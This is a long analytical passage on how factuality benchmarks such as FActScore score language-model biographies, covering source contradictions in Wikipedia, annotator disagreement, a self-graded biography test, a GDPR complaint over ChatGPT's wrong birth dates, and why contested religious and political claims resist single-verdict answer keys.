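Wikidata can represent some of these disputes. It stores each fact as a statement with a property, a value and, ideally, a reference. *The disambiguation of people names in biological collections* gives the example of a date of death with a link to an obituary as its reference. It also stresses that Wikidata is not a primary source for biographical data, so the reliability of a date in Wikidata depends on its reference.

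In Wikidata, one property can have several values. If two sources give different birth dates, volunteers can enter both, attach a reference to each, and mark one as preferred. They can also record which calendar a date uses, that it is accurate only to the year or decade, or that the value is unknown. Wikidata can therefore record Washington's two birth dates and the fact that Trailanga's is unknown, if someone enters them.

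Much of this detail can disappear when a tester turns the data into an answer key. If volunteers have marked one birth date as preferred, a simple query returns only that date. Laouenan and colleagues needed a single year for each person, so they usually took Wikidata's when the sources conflicted. This rule is sensible for studying millions of lives, where a few wrong years hardly matter. But a tester who used the resulting database as ground truth would see only one year per person and might not notice that the sources had conflicted.

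### Contradictions within Wikipedia

FActScore assumes that the evidence source doesn't contradict itself. Semnani and colleagues tested this for Wikipedia as a whole. They drew 700 claims at random from its articles and had an AI agent called CLAIRE search the rest of the encyclopedia for text that contradicted them. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate is probably higher, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions and people checked only the claims it had flagged.

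The 3.3% covers every kind of article, so the rate for biographies could be higher or lower. Semnani and colleagues report that history is the worst subject, at 17.7%, while mathematics is much better, at 5.6%. But even the mathematics figure is well above 3.3%, so the subject percentages must measure something other than the share of claims with a confirmed contradiction.

Wikipedia's articles conflict on the age of the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa. According to the article on his colleague Oscar Niemeyer, Costa was 29 when he received a government commission in 1936. Costa's own article gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34 for most of that year. If a model repeats the wrong age, the judge model's verdict depends on which article it reads.

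An editor could easily correct Costa's age, and most contradictions seem to be similar errors. Semnani and colleagues collected 331 contradictions from Wikipedia's more important articles and sorted them by type. Conflicts between numbers made up 54.7%, and in 23.0% of all cases the numbers differed by only one, often in a date or year. Different definitions of a term accounted for 10.6% and different ways of categorizing something for 2.1%. Only these last two groups, about one in eight contradictions, resemble the dispute over Luther's nationality, which correcting an error would not resolve.

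Contradictions also affect datasets built on Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing automatic fact-checkers, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported also conflict with something else in Wikipedia. One such claim concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A fact-checker that found the table first would use it to reject a correct claim.

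Software can't yet be trusted to find these conflicts by itself. Given one contradicted claim and one consistent claim, the best automatic system that Semnani and colleagues tested ranked the contradicted one as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Namesakes were a common cause of false alarms. For example, one Wikipedia article says Jonathan Browning was born in 1805 and another says 1859, but the first date belongs to a gunmaker and the second to his son.

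Inconsistencies within Wikipedia probably have little effect on a biography score. If 3.3% of the claims in a 35-claim biography had conflicting evidence in Wikipedia, that would be about one claim, and the support rate could change by at most about three percentage points. By comparison, changing the judge model moved GPT-4's support rate by more than 20 points on the same biographies. The inconsistencies could still matter when two models score within a point or two of each other.

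### When two careful readers disagree

A claim can be disputed even when its source is consistent. In the 2023 FActScore study, pairs of annotators agreed on 91% of claims overall. Min and colleagues sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause.

| Cause | Share of disagreements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fact has more than one interpretation | 21% | Gerhard Fischer was an inventor |
| The claim is subjective | 21% | The actor Chadwick Boseman became an African American pioneer |
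| The source implies the claim but doesn't state it | 16% | The cricketer Jack Leach "has since" joined the England Test team |
| The answer depends on how strict the checker is | 11% | A building was the first in Edmonton with a LEED environmental certificate |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | Tim Fischer became an ambassador in 2009 |
| Two people have similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |
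| An annotator made a mistake | 21% | Jack Leach bats left-handed |

Min and colleagues conclude that about 70% of the disagreements arose because it was debatable whether the source supported the claim. More careful checking would not have removed them.

The main example in Min and colleagues' paper is Gerhard Fischer, who patented a metal detector in 1931. Wikipedia's article about him is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but Alexander Graham Bell had made a metal detector in 1881, and Min and colleagues conclude that Fischer commercialized the device and did not invent it. One annotator could accept the claim that Fischer was an inventor because of the title and the patent, and another could reject it because of Bell. The dates are undisputed, but the annotators have to decide how original someone's work must be before the person counts as an inventor.

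The claim that Boseman was a producer raises a similar question. He produced one music video, so the claim is true in a narrow sense, but he wasn't known as a producer and Wikipedia didn't call him one. According to Wikipedia, the Edmonton building was the city's first project to reach the "Gold" level of the certificate, so a strict checker would want to know whether an earlier building had reached a lower level.

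The 70% is a share of the disagreements, not of all claims. If the annotators disagreed on 9% of claims and 70% of those were debatable, then about 6% of all claims were debatable, or roughly two in a biography of 35 claims. This supports Min and colleagues' view that such cases are rare in biographies.

The sample also seems to have been very small, with about 19 disagreements, 13 of them debatable, since every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/19. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% runs from about 43% to 87%, so the debatable share of all claims could be from about 4% to 8%. The examples all come from PerplexityAI, which often copied opinions from web pages, so debatable claims may be rarer in the other models' biographies.

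High agreement between annotators also doesn't show that the facts are undisputed, because both annotators read the same encyclopedia and followed the same rules. If Wikipedia gave only Eva Perón's false birth year, both would have accepted it. The 91% measures how consistently people compare a claim with Wikipedia, which is all that FActScore requires. Min and colleagues didn't set out to measure how often historians would disagree about the same claims.

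### From a date of birth to "cult leader"

The examples so far can be put in a rough order by how much judgement a checker needs to reach a verdict.

| Claim | What the checker has to decide |
|---|---|
| Lúcio Costa was born on 27 February 1902 | Which record to trust |
| Someone took a doctorate in 2008 | Whether the year is that of the thesis defence or the award of the degree |
| Tim Fischer became an ambassador in 2008 | Whether the announcement or the start of work counts |
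| Martin Luther was German | Whether the word refers to a state or a people |
| Gerhard Fischer was an inventor | How original the work has to be |
| Chadwick Boseman was a pioneer | How important he was, and compared with whom |
| Someone was a cult leader | What makes a group a cult, whether this group was one, and whether the person led it |

The measured rates roughly fit this order. Wikipedia and Wikidata disagree about birth years for 2% of people, and about citizenship and occupation for 10% or 11%. Nobody has comparable figures for claims such as "pioneer" or "cult leader", partly because databases don't usually have a field for them.

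New evidence helps much more with the claims near the top of the table than with those further down. A newly found parish register could settle a birth date, and a government file could show when an ambassador started work, once a checker has chosen which event counts as the start. But even if a complete archive of Gerhard Fischer's papers showed exactly what he built and what he took from others, people could still disagree about whether to call him an inventor.

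"Cult leader" is harder still because it expresses disapproval as well as describing a role. A former and a current member might agree about who founded the group, how it raised money and what it asked of its followers, and still disagree about the label. Such words are much more common in writing about religion and politics, but they also appear in biographies of religious founders and politicians.

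A biography test gives a disputed label the same weight as a founding date, and whether the label counts as correct may depend only on whether the evidence source uses that word.

### Who has authority over a life

If sources can be wrong or incomplete, the subject of a biography might seem the best judge of its accuracy. MonperrusBench applies this idea by having Monperrus grade models' biographies of himself. He argues that this "perfect ground truth" offers a certainty that no test based on outside sources can match.

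He gave each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the incorrect facts in one answer. Thirteen models made no errors, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Grok 4 made nine, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. Some of the errors concerned supposedly settled facts. Models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, and named the wrong university or supervisor. They also credited him with awards he had never won.

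The longest answer was about eight times as long as the shortest, so the error counts are not directly comparable. The shortest, from gpt-5-nano, had no errors, and the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most. Without the number of claims in each answer, it is hard to tell how much of the difference in errors is due to accuracy and how much to length.

Readers can check most of the errors Monperrus lists without relying on his word. A university can confirm when and where he took his doctorate, and award organizations publish their winners. His own knowledge matters most for details that nobody else has recorded. For example, Grok 4 wrote that photography is one of his hobbies. He says it isn't, and he is surely right.

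Memory is also less reliable than "perfect" suggests. Nobody remembers being born, so people learn even their own birth dates from relatives and documents. Memories of education can be wrong too. In *Accuracy and Distortion in Memory for High School Grades* (1996), the psychologists Harry Bahrick, Lynda Hall and Stephanie Berger compared college students' memories of their school grades with the official records. The students recalled 71% of the grades correctly, including 89% of their A grades but only 29% of their D grades, and most of the errors inflated the grade. A professor is unlikely to forget where he took his doctorate, but might well misdate a minor job or project.

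Clerical mistakes are also easier to miss when one person does all the checking. Monperrus reports testing 29 models, but his full table lists 33, and he counts eight errors for GPT-4 in the text but seven in the table. These mistakes hardly affect his conclusions, but a second checker would probably have caught them.

Self-interest seems to be less of a problem in his case. Many of his corrections reject awards and software that the models had credited to him, which makes him look less distinguished. People are generally more believable when they give up credit than when they claim it. The method would be much less reliable with someone who had a reason to mislead. If Eva Perón had graded a model's biography of her, she might well have marked her correct birth year, 1919, as an error.

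Wikipedia lets editors cite what people publish about themselves, such as a personal website, under certain conditions. The claim must not be unduly self-serving or extraordinary, must not involve other people, and must clearly come from the person concerned. The article also must not rely mainly on such material. If Monperrus published his birth year on his website, an editor could cite it. His statement that only his former students wrote a tool called RepairThemAll would probably need another source, because it concerns other people's work.

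Wikipedia also limits what it publishes to protect privacy. Its policy on living people allows a full date of birth only if reliable sources have published it widely or the person apparently doesn't mind. If the person objects, editors are supposed to give only the year. Even a well-known person's exact birth date may therefore be deliberately missing from the source used to check a model's claims.

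### A wrong birthday and European law

In April 2024, the privacy organization noyb filed a legal complaint with the Austrian data protection authority, alleging that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, the privacy activist who founded noyb, confirmed to David Meyer of *Fortune* that he was that public figure (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI's 'hallucinations'*, 2024).

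The complaint relies on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), ChatGPT kept supplying wrong dates instead of telling users that it didn't have the information. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that correction was impossible. It said it could block the date only by also blocking everything else about Schrems.

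ChatGPT's wrong date of birth for Schrems shows a weakness in automatic scoring. If the evidence source doesn't give his full date of birth, a test with three verdicts marks the claim as unverifiable and leaves it out of the precision score. But Schrems knows the date is wrong and presumably has a document to prove it, so he has better evidence than the encyclopedia, and settling the question requires no judgement.

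No regulator has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024 and concluded in September that the case was not for Austria alone. The complaint reached a unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025. Noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the complaint as pending two years and five months after noyb filed it.

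Other attempts to apply the law to ChatGPT have also made little progress. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several violations of the GDPR, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports. In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, after ChatGPT falsely claimed that a man had murdered two of his children. That case is now also with the Irish regulator. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen asks whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data at all. In Jansen's view, that depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

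A right to correction works best when there is a correct version to put in place of the error. A birth certificate would normally show that ChatGPT has someone's birthday wrong, and court records could show that a man has no murder conviction. It would be harder for someone to correct a chatbot that calls them a cult leader, because a regulator would first have to decide what the term means and whether it states a fact or an opinion.

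## Does a biography score set an upper bound?

Documents can settle most of the claims in a biography, while an answer about a religion or a political movement usually contains more disputed labels and judgements. A biography score can therefore look like a best case. On this reasoning, a model with a support rate of 73% on biographies should have a support rate no higher than that on contested subjects. If this upper-bound inference were valid, anyone could use a published biography score as a ceiling for the same model's score on subjects that are much harder to test.

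Min and colleagues did not claim that a biography score sets an upper bound on accuracy about contested subjects, though their choice of biographies as the test may suggest it. They wrote that FActScore does not apply to debatable facts, so on their account such subjects have no meaningful score for a biography score to limit. Zhao and colleagues come closer to the claim. They tested models on people, places and things that users had mentioned to a chatbot, and they suggest that a model has to master these before it can give factual answers. On this view, a model that can't describe a political party accurately won't explain the party's part in a dispute accurately either. But their point concerns the people and things in the user's own question, so it doesn't imply that accuracy about a sample of unrelated people limits accuracy about the party.

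### What the inference assumes

The upper-bound inference needs four premises:

- Biographical claims are easier to check than claims about the contested subject.
- The model knows biographical facts at least as well.
- The judge model makes no more mistakes on biographical claims.
- The prompts are otherwise comparable, for instance in how well documented their subjects are.

Even with all four, the result depends on how the judge treats a contested claim. Suppose a model makes ten claims about a border war between two invented countries. Seven correctly give dates, places and commanders, and the other three blame one country for starting the war. A school textbook from the other country supports all ten claims, for a support rate of 100%. An encyclopedia that describes both countries' accounts without choosing between them supports only the seven, for a rate of 70%.

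In both cases, contested claims lower the support rate only if the evidence source doesn't support them or the judge marks them as unsupported, and a one-sided source may support them.

### A simple model

A formula makes it easier to see when the inference holds. The support rate S on any subject is

S = (1 − d) × [t × k + (1 − t) × f] + d × s

where

- d is the share of claims that are contested,
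- t is the share of the other, settled claims that are true,
- k is the probability that the judge marks a true settled claim as supported,
- f is the probability that it marks a false settled claim as supported,
- s is the share of contested claims that it marks as supported.

The expression in square brackets is the support rate on settled claims alone. The formula has no separate term for true contested claims, because informed people disagree about which ones are true.

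The value of k depends on both the evidence source and the judge. If the source contains support for 89% of the true claims, and the judge recognizes that support 90% of the time, k is about 0.8. Switching to a source with less coverage lowers k even if the judge is just as good.

The table gives three invented cases. The model is equally accurate on the settled facts in all three, but k is higher for the contested subject. This might happen if reference works cover a major political movement more fully than they cover minor politicians and actors.

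| Case | d | t | k | f | s | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | – | 72.5% |
| Contested subject, balanced source | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 63% |
| Contested subject, one-sided source | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 84% |

The biography score is a correct upper bound with the balanced source, but the model exceeds it by more than 11 points with the one-sided source, despite having no additional knowledge. The two scores are equal when s is about 0.515, so in this example the bound holds only if the judge accepts no more than about half of the contested claims.

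The same calculation works for other values. If B is the support rate on biographies and C is the support rate on the settled claims about the contested subject, the bound holds as long as

s ≤ C − (C − B) / d

In the example, B is 0.725 and C is 0.815. The next table shows how the highest allowed value of s changes with the share of contested claims.

| Share of claims that are contested | Highest s at which the bound holds |
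|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 20% | 0.365 |
| 30% | 0.515 |
| 50% | 0.635 |
| 100% | 0.725 |

When only one claim in ten is contested, the biography score isn't an upper bound even if the judge rejects every contested claim, because the settled claims alone bring the support rate to 73.4%. Treating the score as an upper bound is therefore least safe when few claims are contested. That could be the case for many answers about religion and politics, which may consist largely of dates, names and places.

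If B and C are equal, the condition reduces to s ≤ B, so the bound holds whenever the judge accepts contested claims no more often than biographical ones.

Setting d to zero for biographies is a simplification. Disagreements between annotators in the 2023 study suggest that about 6% of biographical claims are debatable. At that rate, the biography score in the example would be between 68% and 74%, depending on how many of the debatable claims the judge accepted.

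The value of k could also be much lower than 0.8. Amatya and colleagues' judge accepted 35.1% of biographical claims, but their human audit implies that about 57% were true. On those figures, the judge accepted only about six in ten of the true claims. A low k doesn't invalidate the bound if k is equally low on other subjects, but the audit has no separate figures for biographies and other prompts.

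### Biographies against broader questions

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 provide a good check on whether biographies are an easy subject, because the company used the same judge on three sets of prompts. One set was the FActScore biographies, and the other two came from LongFact, a collection of questions that require long, detailed answers. Jafari and colleagues count 2,280 LongFact prompts on 38 topics, all written by a language model. According to OpenAI, some are about specific objects, such as a person or a place, and others are about broad concepts.

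The first three columns of numbers show the share of claims with errors when the models could not browse the web, and the last three show the share when they could. The GPT-5 models with "thinking" in their names reason before answering, as do o3 and o4-mini.

| Model | Concepts | Objects | Biographies | Concepts, browsing | Objects, browsing | Biographies, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
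| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | – | – | – |

Biographies are not the easiest subject, since they have the highest error rates for every model, with and without browsing. The concept questions always have the lowest, and the questions about specific objects fall in between. Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 3.7% on biographies and 1.1% on the concept questions, so its biography result was not a best case.

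The upper-bound inference is about support rates, however, and an error rate isn't necessarily 100% minus the support rate. OpenAI's judge, o3, could make up to three web searches per claim and was instructed to answer "unsure" if a claim was ambiguous or the evidence inconclusive. OpenAI doesn't state how it counted those answers. If it didn't count them as errors, gpt-5-thinking's support rate without browsing was 96.3% minus the unsure share on biographies, and 98.9% minus the unsure share on concepts. The biography score would then still be an upper bound if the unsure share was at least 2.6 percentage points higher on concepts than on biographies.

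That is possible for gpt-5-thinking but implausible for the older models. For the bound to hold, the unsure share on concepts would have to be 18.3 points higher for o3 and 35.4 points higher for o4-mini.

When o3 could browse, the gap between biographies and concepts shrank from 18.3 points to 1.2. Browsing was the main change, and the judge and the questions stayed essentially the same. This suggests that most of the gap came from what the model could remember about people, not from the judge or from biographies being harder to check. For these models working from memory, the result contradicts the premise that models know biographical facts at least as well as other facts.

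The prompts also changed which model looked better. Without browsing, o3 made fewer errors than o4-mini on biographies but more than twice as many on concepts. A tester therefore can't safely assume that even the ranking of two models on biographies will hold elsewhere.

Some of the gap in this comparison may come from how well known the subjects are rather than from the difference between people and concepts. The FActScore prompts deliberately include obscure people, while a language model that makes up questions will probably produce questions about subjects that are well covered in its training data. But a published FActScore result is based on the same mix of people, so it is no safer as an upper bound for better-known subjects.

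### The same prompt for every subject

Zhao and colleagues controlled more of the conditions by using the same prompt and checking method for every subject. The earlier comparison of people, places and computing showed only five of their 15 models. The following results are averages of the published support rates for all 15.

| Kind of subject | Average support rate against web pages |
|---|---|
| Computing | 89.7% |
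| Places | 89.7% |
| Culture and entertainment | 88.4% |
| Finance | 86.7% |
| People | 79.1% |

For most of these models, the score on people would have worked better as a lower bound. The gap was widest for the weakest models. Mistral 7B had a support rate of 58.9% on people and 81.6% on finance, while GPT-4o had 88.2% and 91.1%. Amatya and colleagues also found lower scores on biographies. When they checked their unmodified model against web search results, its support rate was 35.1% on biographies and 61.8% on general prompts.

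One plausible reason is that biographies are so specific. Min and colleagues chose them partly for this quality, because precise statements are easy to check, but such statements are also easy to get wrong. Only one year is correct for a person's doctorate, and a model that has only partly learned the person's details may well give another. A general statement, such as that a programming library helps developers process data, is much harder to get wrong. A model can therefore make many unsupported claims about a subject that is easy to judge, although the upper-bound inference assumes that such subjects are also easy to get right.

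None of these studies measured how specific the claims were, so this explanation is untested. It would apply to contested subjects only if a model wrote about them in more general terms than about people. An answer that names a movement's founders and dates each of its splits could be as specific as a biography.

The results from OpenAI and from Zhao and colleagues undermine the idea that models do best on biographies, but they don't show how judges handle contested claims. Zhao and colleagues sorted their subjects into 20 categories, none of which was religion or politics, and OpenAI did not publish results by LongFact topic.

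### People and politics in GPT-4.1's knowledge

One audit, in *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), does separate people from politics. The project extracted 100 million short statements about 6.1 million subjects from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each statement had three parts, such as "Merlion statue, designer, Lim Nang Seng". As with LLMpedia, the process started with Vannevar Bush and spread to the names that came up.

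Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Mining the Mind*, give the accuracy of a sample of these statements in seven domains.

| Subject of the statement | False | True | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 17.5% | 75.7% | 6.8% |
| People | 19.3% | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Organizations | 20.0% | 72.2% | 7.8% |
| Business | 23.0% | 68.9% | 8.1% |
| Science | 23.8% | 70.6% | 5.6% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 67.5% | 8.4% |
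| Politics | 27.3% | 72.7% | 0% |

This table seems to support the upper-bound inference more. People come second of the seven, and politics has the highest share of false statements. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 mirrors polarized political debate and so makes confident assertions that are often wrong.

The sample is probably too small to support that explanation. Hu and colleagues automatically checked 1,000 random statements against web search results and found 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. Neither paper gives the number of statements in each domain. The smallest sample that would produce the percentages for politics is 11 statements, three of them false. With 11 statements, the 95% confidence interval for the false share would run from about 6% to 61%. With 44 statements, 12 of them false, it would run from about 15% to 43%, which still includes the 19.3% false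 share for people.

The comparison also depends on whether the tester counts false statements or true ones. The share of false statements is 8 points higher for politics than for people, but the share of true ones is only 1.5 points lower. Most of the 8-point gap arises because the judge put no political statements in the "plausible" category. Even with several hundred statements in each group, a gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

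Hu and colleagues also had 100 statements assessed by hand. Of these, 75% were judged true, almost exactly the same share as in the automatic check, but only 14% were judged false. They could not decide the rest, mostly because parts of the statements made no sense. The automatic judge may therefore label too many statements false, although with only 100 statements the difference could also be chance.

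More importantly, a statement about politics can be false without being contested. Ghosh and colleagues describe one error that names William McKinley, the American president who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. Nobody disputes that this is wrong. Of 50 statements that they could not verify as correct, 32 paired a real subject with a wrong value, usually taken from something related. The audit therefore mainly measures t, how often the model is right about settled facts, and provides little information about d or s.

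People may rank higher in this project than in the other studies because GPT-4.1 supplied the names itself and selected what to state about each person, so it could keep to the better-known facts. In a biography test, the model has to describe whichever person the tester names. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the good results for people and places to documentation, which is compatible with this explanation. Even so, the model was not reliable on all basic facts. Hu and colleagues found that both GPT and Llama gave a birth date for the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that didn't match Wikipedia's.

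### How judges treat contested claims

The premise about the judge is harder to test, because the published checks rarely compare its mistakes across subjects. OpenAI reports a human check of its judge only for typical ChatGPT conversations, not for the biographies or LongFact, so the judge could have been more accurate on one of these sets than on another.

A judge's error can vary even between biographies of the same people. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge, its error was 6.8 points on its own biographies and only 0.8 points on PerplexityAI's. If k and f can vary this much with the writing, a tester can't assume they stay constant when the subject changes as well.

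For contested claims, the judge's instructions may matter more than its ability. When the evidence was ambiguous, OpenAI's judge had to answer "unsure", while the judge in Zhu's study of politicians had to choose "likely true". OpenAI's rule pushes s, the share of contested claims counted as supported, towards 0 if a tester counts only "true" as supported, and Zhu's rule pushes it towards 1 if "likely true" also counts. With 30% of claims contested, raising s from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 21 percentage points to the support rate, even with the same model and evidence source.

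Contested claims affect an error rate differently. Under OpenAI's rule, a judge that follows its instructions should mark many contested claims as unsure and few as false. If unsure answers don't count as errors, a model could have both a very low error rate and a low support rate on a contested subject. A tester who publishes only the error rate could then conclude that the model does better on contested subjects than on biographies, while one who publishes only the support rate could conclude the reverse.

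The choice of judge can also affect the results. It made a material difference in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which uses a panel of language models to compare the political neutrality of Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. The paper also warns that judge models may shift their ratings in response to markers of identity, which seem more likely to affect judgments about a political movement than about a date of birth. This evidence is indirect, because rating neutrality is a different task from checking a claim against a source. The researchers had also not yet compared the models' ratings with human ones.

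The evidence source may also raise s. A model that has learned from Wikipedia to call a group a cult is likely to do so in a biography, and a judge that checks the claim against Wikipedia will mark it as supported. The support rate on contested claims could therefore be high only because the model's wording matches Wikipedia's.

The way a model phrases an answer can change d. "The group is a cult" is a contested claim, but "several former members call the group a cult" is a claim about what people have said, which a newspaper interview could settle. A model that attributes disputed opinions in this way makes fewer contested claims on the same subject. It may then have a higher support rate than one that states them as fact, provided that the splitting step keeps the attribution. OpenAI partly guards against losing the attribution by instructing the judge not to count a claim as an error if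 the evidence contradicts the extracted claim but not the original answer.

### The version that survives

A weaker version of the bound holds if t, k and f are no higher on the contested subject than on biographies, s is no higher than the biography support rate, and the judge accepts true claims more often than false ones. Under these conditions, the support rate on settled claims can't exceed the biography rate. The overall support rate is a weighted average of the rates on settled and contested claims, and since neither exceeds the biography rate, the average can't either.

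To come close to meeting these conditions, a tester would have to use biographies of people who are as well documented as the subject. In 2023, the share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported ranged from 16% for the most obscure people to 80% for the most famous, so the average of 58.3% was a poor upper bound for a political movement that everyone has heard of. Saeed and Razniewski found a similar pattern in LLMpedia, where the share of unverifiable claims was highest on the topic that Wikipedia covered least well.

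Both sets of answers would also need the same evidence source, judge and instructions. Switching the source from web search results to Wikipedia lowered the support rate of Amatya and colleagues' unmodified model by 21 points on the same biographies. A tester who checked biographies against Wikipedia and political answers against the web could easily find a higher score on politics for that reason alone. The tester would also need to treat abstentions the same way in both tests, because a model that declines to describe obscure people but answers every question about politics removes some of its weakest answers from the biography score only.

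Even a careful match leaves s unknown. To find out whether the judge accepts contested claims less often than biographical ones, the tester has to identify a sample of contested claims and check the judge's verdicts on them. This is already much of the work of testing the contested subject directly, so the bound saves little effort.

A biography score is more useful for estimating a model's accuracy on the settled claims in an answer about a contested subject. If a model gets 90% of the settled facts right about famous people, a sensible first guess is that it will get roughly 90% of the dates and places right in its account of an equally famous movement. That guess is uncertain because the studies above found large differences between subjects, and it doesn't apply to the answer's disputed claims.

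Another option is to measure the share of all claims that are both settled and true, which is (1 − d) × t. In the worked example, this share is 90% for biographies and 63% for the contested subject, whichever source the tester uses. Contested claims can only lower the share, so it is closer to what people probably mean when they treat a biography score as a best case. But it can still be higher on the contested subject if the model knows that subject much better. For example, the share is 60% for biographies of obscure people with a t of 0.6, but 66.5% for a subject with a t of 0.95 and 30% contested claims. The published support rates also don't measure this share.

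Even a valid upper bound becomes less informative as models improve. In 2023, an upper bound of 58% would have been a useful warning about ChatGPT. In OpenAI's test with browsing, gpt-5-thinking had errors in 1.0% of its biographical claims. If the judge had marked all the other claims as true, the upper bound would be 99%, which is compatible with almost any level of accuracy on a contested subject.

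## Religion and political movements: what makes a claim contested

Dividing claims into settled and contested was enough for the upper-bound formula, but a tester judging claims about a religion or a political movement needs finer distinctions. A single verdict can fail for several reasons, and some claims about controversial subjects are as easy to check as a birth date.

### Five kinds of claim

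Two examples are a church and a political movement. Joseph Smith founded the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, widely known as the Mormon church, in New York State. The African National Congress (ANC) fought white minority rule in South Africa and has been in government since 1994.

| Kind of claim | Latter-day Saints | ANC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Smith founded the church in 1830 | The ANC began in 1912 |
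| Report of a belief | Members believe that Smith translated the Book of Mormon from gold plates | The ANC held that South Africa belonged to everyone who lived there |
| True within a tradition or legal system | Smith was a prophet | The ANC was an illegal organization |
| Causal or historical judgement | The church gave up polygamy because of government pressure | The ANC's armed struggle hastened the end of apartheid |
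| Label | The church is a cult | The ANC was a terrorist organization |

People who disagree bitterly about the church or the ANC still agree on when each was founded. A report of what someone believes can also be checked, because it can be true even if the belief is false. A judge model can check the claim about the gold plates against the church's account of its own teaching, without evidence that the plates existed. The main difficulty is that official teaching can differ from what members believe.

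The ANC's supporters would agree that it was an illegal organization under South African law from 1960 to 1990. "Joseph Smith was a prophet" is different, because making it checkable by adding "according to the church" changes its meaning. A believer who says it means that Smith really was a prophet, not just that the church teaches it.

Documents can narrow a dispute about causes without ending it. In 1887, Congress dissolved the LDS Church as a corporation and allowed the government to seize much of its property. Three years later, the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, advised members against marriages that the law prohibited. The church teaches that he acted on a revelation, while a historian may emphasize the 1887 law, and the two explanations are compatible. To judge the ANC's armed struggle, a historian has to estimate how long apartheid would have lasted without it, given the sanctions,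 strikes and economic trouble of the same years, and no archive contains that answer.

Labels such as "cult" and "terrorist" are contested because people apply different tests to the same word. Some evangelical writers call the Latter-day Saints a cult because the church departs from traditional Christian doctrine. In everyday speech the word suggests a leader who controls his followers, and some sociologists have used it neutrally for a group with new religious beliefs. Nobody disputes that the ANC's armed wing set off a car bomb in Pretoria in 1983 that killed 19 people. People disagree about whether such attacks make "terrorist" the right word for a whole movement resisting a state in which most people couldn't vote.

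Wikipedia's style guide advises editors to avoid labels such as "cult" and "terrorist" unless reliable sources use them widely, and in that case to attribute them. A claim that a church is a cult would probably be unverifiable against an article that follows this advice.

### Essentially contested concepts

In his influential paper *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people can disagree endlessly over the proper use of certain concepts without anyone being confused or unreasonable. His examples included democracy, art, social justice and the Christian tradition.

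Gallie set out several conditions for an essentially contested concept. People must use it to credit someone with a valuable achievement, and that achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently. Its meaning must be open to change as circumstances change, and each side must know that others dispute its use of the word. These conditions alone don't show that the sides are arguing about the same thing, so Gallie added that all sides must trace their use of the concept to a shared original example. It must also be plausible that their competition helps sustain or develop what was good in that example.

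"Christian" fits this description well. Latter-day Saints call themselves Christians and believe that Smith restored the church Jesus founded. Many Christians in other churches disagree, partly because Latter-day Saints don't accept the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief about God and Jesus. Both sides look back to Jesus and his first followers but give different weight to the creeds. "Democratic" is contested in a similar way when applied to the ANC, since one person may care most about majority rule and another about how a party treats its opponents.

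Gallie's account explains only some contested claims. It fits "cult" and "terrorist" less well because these words condemn rather than praise, so hardly anyone competes for them. People mostly agree that the words are insults and disagree about who deserves them.

A common objection is that endless disagreement doesn't show that every side is equally right. One definition of "Christian" could be better than the others even if its opponents never accept it. This is a serious objection to anyone who concludes from Gallie that such questions have no correct answer. But it makes little difference to a tester, because putting one verdict on a contested claim in the answer key means taking a side, even though that verdict may well be correct.

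### Answer keys for religious questions

Some disputed religious questions can be checked if they specify a tradition. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with the four main schools of Sunni Islamic law. Its test, FiqhQA, has 120 questions, mostly about worship. Each has four reference answers, one per school, taken from the *Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia*. The model has to answer according to a particular school.

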